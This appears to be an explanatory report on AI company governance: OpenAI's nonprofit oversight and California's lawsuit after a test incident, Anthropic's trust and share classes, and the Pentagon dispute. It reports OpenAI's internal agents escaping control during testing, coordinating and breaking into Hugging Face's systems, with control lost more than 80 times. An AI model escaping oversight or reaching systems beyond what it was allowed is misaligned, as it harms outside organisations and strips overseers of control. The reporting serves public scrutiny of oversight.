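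OpenAI says the pause came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is some evidence that the company can put safety ahead of commercial interests, as the agreements require. But by then OpenAI was also facing public anger and official inquiries, which might have led even a company with no mission to pause. The pause was also fairly short. On August 26 OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest run on August 28.

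### What the committee is known to have done

In July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Little else is publicly known about the committee's role. OpenAI has not made clear whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the tests.

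The SSC's authority over model development was broad enough to cover those decisions. But if the May warning did not reach the leaders responding to the July crash, it probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors either. If it did, it is unclear why the tests continued.

Not For Private Gain is only partly right in arguing that the attorneys general had secured commitments on "precisely these types of decisions". The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions applies to the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC), but on-call staff made the decision on June 27. The rule does little good if a problem never reaches the directors, although they are still responsible for the system in which those staff worked.

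The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that rule. The attack alone cannot prove a breach, since directors can be careless about safety without putting stockholders first. A deliberate decision to trade safety for stockholders' interests would be better evidence. Not For Private Gain cites a report in The Information that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is true and the directors approved the technique, they should be able to explain how that choice served the mission.

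### Compliance with the agreements after a year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated the company compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight, mostly because no public information suggested a breach. The other seven were in doubt, partly met or not yet due. The table gives the ratings that matter most for oversight and what has happened since.

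| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's rating | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation can appoint and remove the PBC's directors | Compliant | It still holds the special shares that give it this power |
| The SSC can require safeguards or stop a release | Compliant | Two formal requests for delay |
| A contract gives the SSC a right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
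| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the PBC's certificate; its effect is unclear |
| The PBC supplies the Foundation with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No staff known to work on oversight |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The PBC reports publicly on the mission every year | To be determined | No report known by early December |

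The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced work on grants and general operations, and as of September the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the nonprofit's oversight duties. Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the agreements do not require the Foundation to do, so the remark proves little by itself. The lack of staff is a more serious problem, because a committee without its own investigators has to rely on what the company tells it. Before the attack, important information did not reach the right people even inside the company.

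Christiano's appointment met the deadline, although *OpenAI Report Card* says it came "at the last minute" and suggests it was a public relations move during the uproar over the attack. The timing looks like a response to pressure, but OpenAI chose a well-known safety researcher, and Not For Private Gain had asked for someone with expertise in overseeing the PBC. By contrast, the two directors OpenAI added in July, both chief executives of financial companies, serve on both boards. OpenAI announced their appointment on the day it admitted that its agents were behind the attack.

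The annual report would be the natural place for OpenAI to explain what the committee did. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in it when the SSC had delayed models, how it learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it had. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the coalition expected the report soon after its September review. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. It might dispute exactly when the first year ends, but this is one of the few promises that anyone can check without internal records.

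The campaign site's judgment that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent" is fair. Its verdict on safety is harsher and less reliable. Its summary accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but the site's own details date these closures over roughly two years, so at least one must have come earlier. OpenAI points to its published technical reports, stronger monitoring and delayed training. These improve how it tests models, but they do not address the critics' complaint that the Foundation is not independent enough to notice the next problem.

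### The Foundation's rights after a listing

The Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had taken the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which comes from its special shares. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to create another class of stock that votes on directors. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any such approval.

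Selling new shares could still weaken the Foundation's position. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and the coalition calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

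### How SB 53 makes a safety framework enforceable

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. For years companies could ignore their own frameworks with little legal risk. Since the start of 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

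California's AI safety law lets a company decide most of what goes into the safety document that the state can enforce. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. This gives a company an obvious reason to promise less in that document.

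Not For Private Gain contends that OpenAI did just that. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. The coalition calls the new framework "watered-down" because it lacks or weakens four parts of the old one:

- OpenAI will stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level in biological and chemical research, hacking, or AI research.
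- OpenAI will work with outside parties on evaluations, where the new framework says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".
- A named group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient.
- The rules cover models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new framework applies largely to those it releases.

The comparison supports the coalition's claim about content better than its claim about motive. OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the new framework also covers a risk category that the older one does not, "loss of control."

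The last difference on the coalition's list matters most here, because an internal model drove the Hugging Face attack. A law that enforces only the newer framework may not cover the kind of testing that went wrong. European law may have a similar gap. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models, but according to The Next Web (2026), it is unsettled whether this duty applies to a model that was never on the market.

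OpenAI's critics also accuse it of breaking the weaker framework, in which it said it would assess each new model in four categories and assign a risk tier in each. Forlini found no tiers in what OpenAI published about three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. If it assigned tiers privately, the dispute may depend on whether it had to publish them. If the state proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is negligible for a company that had just raised $122 billion.

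The older framework has problems too. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 the framework still did not mention the Foundation's separate role or the SSC's power to stop a release. It also set out no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI was supposed to update it before any model got there. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, announced that Astra had reached that level in hacking, but the company had not yet made the update. The framework still influenced what OpenAI did, since in August the company had paused much of its work on Astra until it could add stronger security.

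*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, reports that OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the attack to support adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, but objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. Supporting a stronger law is still useful because a legal duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors and reduce the commercial cost of being careful.

### Federal and state inquiries

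State officials were investigating OpenAI before the attack. In June, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that New York had demanded records on subjects including advertising, personal data and the treatment of children. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Altman. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Andy Ogles, who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote that he wanted to understand how companies could make their testing more secure (Ogles (2026)). The Democrat Greg Casar had asked for records of the agents' activity, and in a later letter his office called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September.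 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called it "reckless" not to have acted more drastically once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report. He gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to TechSpot.

In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission and Congress can expose what happened, and the commission can act against deceptive conduct, but neither supervises OpenAI's charitable mission. Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware have agreements that require OpenAI to put that mission first in safety decisions.

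### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court, which also hears disputes under his agreement with the company. When he announced that agreement a year earlier, Bonta said it would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He now accused OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety".

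Bonta based that accusation on state laws rather than the agreement, although it sounds like a breach of the agreement's central promise. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community.

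Under the first law, Bonta can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. His office alleges that OpenAI claimed to test dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. If the court accepts this argument, a company could be liable for safety promises it left out of its SB 53 framework. Public nuisance law concerns the danger itself, so it may not matter that OpenAI never released the model.

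Bonta would have found it much harder to win a case about the mission. He would probably have needed to show what the directors or the SSC knew, and that they put something else ahead of the mission. His office says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It alleges the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

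If those allegations are true, the attorney general has not been able to monitor OpenAI as closely as supporters of the agreement hoped. The agreement entitles his office to meet the PBC's senior staff every quarter, but nothing about these meetings is public, and he evidently did not learn enough from them to make subpoenas unnecessary.

The state is suing both the PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to restrain the business, and it treats the two as a single "OpenAI" in its allegations. This fits the critics' view that the Foundation has too little independence. The suit could also leave the charity paying for failures in the business it oversees.

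*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from practices that Bonta calls risky. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests models more than SB 53's penalties could. The judge would also be applying general laws, and so would not need to decide what benefits humanity.

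OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it since the attack and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which supports his point. But Not For Private Gain attributes those incidents to an outside contractor's mistakes in setting up the tests, and found large-scale coordination among agents only in OpenAI's case. The comparison also does not explain why OpenAI continued after its staff had seen warnings.

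OpenAI's published account and the complaint disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack, and the court may have to settle the question. Bonta's office says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In August, OpenAI wrote that its own security alert on July 19 led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI found out roughly a week after the attack began.

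The state's allegations remain unproven. By early December, less than three weeks after Bonta filed the suit, there were no reports of a ruling or a settlement.

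## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and the stock market listing

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no charity above it for an attorney general to supervise. Its mission depends on a purpose clause in its certificate of incorporation and on the people who choose its directors. Since 2023 these have included the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a majority in most stockholder votes.

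### The purpose clause

Anthropic reworded its purpose early on. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 has "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead, and Anthropic kept nearly the same words in its 2026 registration statement. Willison (2026) compared copies of the certificate that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from Delaware.

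Directors can better defend delaying a profitable model under the newer wording, since a delay that costs money this year may still benefit humanity later. The wording also helps a director who wants to release the model, because Anthropic has long argued that its safety research depends on commercial success. A court would have little to judge the company against under either version.

### The trust's design

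Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust that holds Class T stock. This stock has almost no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove part of the board.

Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme situations and did not expect them to intervene in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually went together. For example, the trustees could make sure that leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than try above all to be first to market.

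The board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Three lawyers who helped design the trust compare this to how hospital directors are replaced (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). They add that trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments.

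The trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information. It must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) gives two examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure*: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares.

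Being notified of a decision does not by itself give the trust the power to block it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But loops assumes that the trustees would have to do this through the directors they elect, which makes the number of those directors important.

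### Trustees and directors since 2023

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed three others in October 2026:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
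- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The fifth seat was empty. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He was still a trustee when Bernanke joined in June but had left by October.

Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in that field. The original trustees included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can ask Anthropic for resources, which may include technical help, but challenging management's reading of a worrying test result will be harder for them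 than it would have been for Christiano.

The trust's share of the board grew roughly as planned. At first it could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. By October 2026, loops counted seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. The trust had filled three of its four seats, electing Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

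The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left the board split three to three, and Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees may have wanted to wait until the terms of the listing were settled. But for at least four months they lacked the majority Anthropic had promised them.

### Secret terms and the stockholders' override

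Critics have long complained that the trust's governing agreement was secret and that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic disclosed this override in 2023 and called it a "failsafe", reasoning that such an experimental structure was unlikely to be right at the first attempt. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

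Without the agreement, outsiders could not judge how strong the trust was. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted the override and some stockholders' right to enforce the trust's terms. If a few large investors held enough stock to use the override, the trustees could never seriously oppose them. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* analysed the public part of the arrangement and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust would come from the unseen agreement. Later, loops agreed, having found nothing in the certificate that let stockholders overrule the trustees. The trust had also joined a separate voting agreement, which might have limited whom it could elect.

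The secrecy complaint is now largely out of date. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among them. Anthropic could have published these agreements years earlier, but did so only when it wanted to raise money from the public.

The criticism that Anthropic's trust can be overridden still applies. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, can overrule it if they act together.

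### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to the Associated Press, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors bought only one of its five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
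| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

The Class F share separates the founders' votes from their wealth. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but neither this nor the sale of new shares to the public would reduce their votes. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

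The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Rijo found that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares, which gives him some extra influence over that split.

The trust and the founders have different kinds of power, which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns readers not to add together. The founders decide what goes to a general stockholder vote, and the trust's share counts only in the election of Class T directors. The two meet on the board, whose seats are filled in three ways according to Ortutay:

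- The trust alone elects three directors.
- Stockholders elect three in a general vote, which the founders control.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require its members to be independent, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power and is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The exemption has therefore helped a founder gain influence over the trust's fourth director.

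Anthropic can accurately tell investors that Class T directors make up a majority of its board. But the trust can now choose only three directors on its own, whereas before the listing it elected four, apparently without needing anyone's consent.

### A release the trustees want to stop

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that the trustees consider too dangerous to release, and management intends to release it anyway.

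The trustees cannot forbid the release. Popular AI points out that, under the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can ask to see the test results and can advise the board, but they might not hear of the plan in time, because neither of the two examples of required notice that loops gives is an ordinary product release.

If advice fails, the trustees need the support of four of the seven directors. They can dismiss the three directors whom only they elect and replace them with people who take the danger more seriously. This takes time, and the replacements would not have to follow the trustees' instructions. As directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), they would have to weigh the danger against stockholders' interests for themselves.

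If those three vote to stop the release and the three elected by the founders vote to go ahead, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with management, the trustees would need the nominating committee's consent to remove the director, and a committee controlled by founders has little reason to give it. The founders cannot choose a replacement alone either, because the trust nominates one. The seventh director is therefore likely to be someone both sides accepted before they disagreed.

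The trustees might still win over the seventh director and stop the release. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could then ask the staff to help them overrule the trust. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overcame its board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff and founders could lawfully reach a similar result without anyone resigning. The staff might refuse, since many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, but they also own stock. Those who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares and therefore their vote.

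Suppliers could also press for the release, even though their stock carries no votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that the chip company Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for its chips. A delay that pushed revenue below a target could cost Anthropic much more than the lost sales, and directors who wanted to stop the release would have to accept that risk too.

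### What a lawsuit costs before and after the listing

A stockholder who thought the board had neglected the public could try to sue, but before the listing Delaware law required a 2% stake, which almost no one had. KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would have been worth $30 billion. Even a co-founder, with about 1.4% of the shares, could not have sued alone.

The listing cut the stake needed to sue to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A foundation or pension fund could hold that much stock, or a few dozen campaigners could pool it. The trust could not sue by itself, because its single share has no financial value.

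The lower threshold makes a suit cheaper to bring, but not necessarily easier to win. The *Drakes Landing* ruling would probably protect directors who had read and debated the safety tests. The lower threshold also helps investors who think Anthropic gives up too much profit for safety, and they may have more money for lawyers than campaigners do.

### Signs of the trust's influence

The trust's clearest influence so far is on who sits on the board. Two of the directors it chose, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026. Anthropic says the trustees advise its leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society, but how often management follows that advice is harder to establish.

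The best-known decision of this kind came in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

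Anthropic therefore gave up general sales of its most capable model for about two months, the sort of caution it had wanted the trust to encourage. But the decision is weak evidence of the trustees' influence, because Anthropic's founders had warned about dangerous AI since before the trust existed and might have held the model back without any advice. The trust's influence would be much clearer if management had first opposed a restriction and then accepted it because of the trustees.

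### Who measures the public benefit

Anthropic has promised to report on its public benefit every year, twice as often as Delaware requires, and it made its first report public. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and says the report sets out "how we define success".

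That definition has five parts, which Anthropic calls pillars:

- The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
- AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

All five describe a future state of the world, and Anthropic acknowledges that it directly controls only some of the outcomes, so it is hard to say what would count as failure. If AI safety never becomes a universal practice, Anthropic could reasonably blame its rivals or Congress.

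Most of Amodei's examples in the foreword are useful things people have done with Claude. Security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and health workers in Burkina Faso used it to spot a rise in pneumonia cases. These benefits are real, but they also come from selling or promoting the product. They do not help a reader judge what Anthropic does when the public's interest conflicts with its revenue. Ortutay's experts similarly thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The report ends with a commentary from the trust, which is the natural place for someone without a financial stake to disagree with management.

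Anthropic's other new commitment, a Public Benefit Fund, involves more money. The company announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that the Fund would receive 5% of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. At the offer price, the first 5% was worth about $70 billion. Anthropic has suggested that the Fund could make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups of people, and has ruled out using its stock for lobbying or political giving.

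The Fund is wealthy, like the OpenAI Foundation, but it has none of the Foundation's power because its Class N shares carry no votes and Anthropic owns it entirely. The company chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. This probably also means that no attorney general will supervise the Fund as a charity and that Anthropic's board will have the final say over its spending. The Fund may do a great deal of good, but it gives nobody outside the company a way to stop a dangerous release.

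### The argument over founder control

In its registration statement, quoted by KSL, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside stockholders. A listed company faces pressure from stockholders every quarter, and those who bought shares at a record valuation may lose patience if Anthropic refuses to sell a model. They could respond by selling their stock, but they could not vote the founders out.

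OpenAI's experience in 2023 also supports Anthropic's case. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its independent directors knew too little about the business to predict how staff would react, and he was reinstated within days. Anthropic's founders work with the staff every day, so a cautious decision from them would be more likely to hold than the same decision from part-time trustees.

Founder control is common among technology companies and has not been bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures may reassure Anthropic's investors, but they are little evidence of whether founders will keep a promise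 that costs them money.

The founders also have a financial interest in the company. At the offer price, each one's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. Even after giving away 80%, each would have a stake of about $4 billion, while the trustees have none. Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so these omissions may reflect its audience more than the founders' intentions.

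Ortutay reports a different worry from Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who described Silicon Valley as a bubble in which people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and doubted that someone inside it would ask the right questions about public benefit. Her concern applies most to sincere founders, because they would see no reason to give way to anyone who disagreed. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argued in his own article that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

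In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and his guest Roberto Tallarita discussed the structure as an experiment in corporate governance. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment in 2023, when it said it was not ready to hold the design out as an example to others. Three years later, it has given the founders more power just as the trust was due to gain its majority. This protects the mission from investors who do not share it, but if the founders misjudge a danger, the trustees have less power to correct them than before.

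The founders' majority will end when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their voting company for 90 days. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Anthropic has also planned in case the Class T share passes to someone not bound by its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but Delaware law would let them decide how much weight to give the public's interest.

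## The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic designed its trust and its founders' votes to resist pressure from stockholders, but in early 2026 the pressure came from a customer, the United States government. The government wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

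### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the final ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits over the dispute. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

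Anthropic accepted military work in general. By January 2026, its terms for the department allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Its usage policy, which the department's suppliers had accepted by contract, banned autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce either ban.

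In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, its chief executive Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

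Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. On February 26 Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

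The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

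Agencies began to comply within hours. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury soon stopped using Claude too. The National Nuclear Security Administration ordered Anthropic to stop work.

### Two laws and two courts

On March 4 Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*. The government had rarely used either power. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use, in September 2025.

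| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the military's technology purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Contracts it can reach | Those for the Defense Department's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
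| Result by early December 2026 | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. It used the D.C. Circuit case to challenge only the designation under section 4713, and the San Francisco case to challenge the other designation, as well as the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

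This arrangement made it hard to win completely. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in the San Francisco case on March 26, but within hours Michael said the designation was still "in full force and effect" under section 4713.

### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which keeps the earlier situation in place until a court decides the case. She called the government's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted by the law firm Fluet, 2026). On August 27 she reached a final decision on much the same grounds.

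The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on matters of public concern. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The two bans had been in place for two years, and no one in government had called them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the press covered the dispute, and the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement. A memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that the government had not shown this.

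She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as covering hidden attacks, not an open argument about contract terms.

The four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide new restrictions in a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could tamper with an update, and that the department tests each version of Claude before using it.

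The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules required. Nothing showed that it had considered less drastic measures. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment himself, although regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin separately found that the penalties violated due process because they took effect before Anthropic had a chance to answer the allegations.

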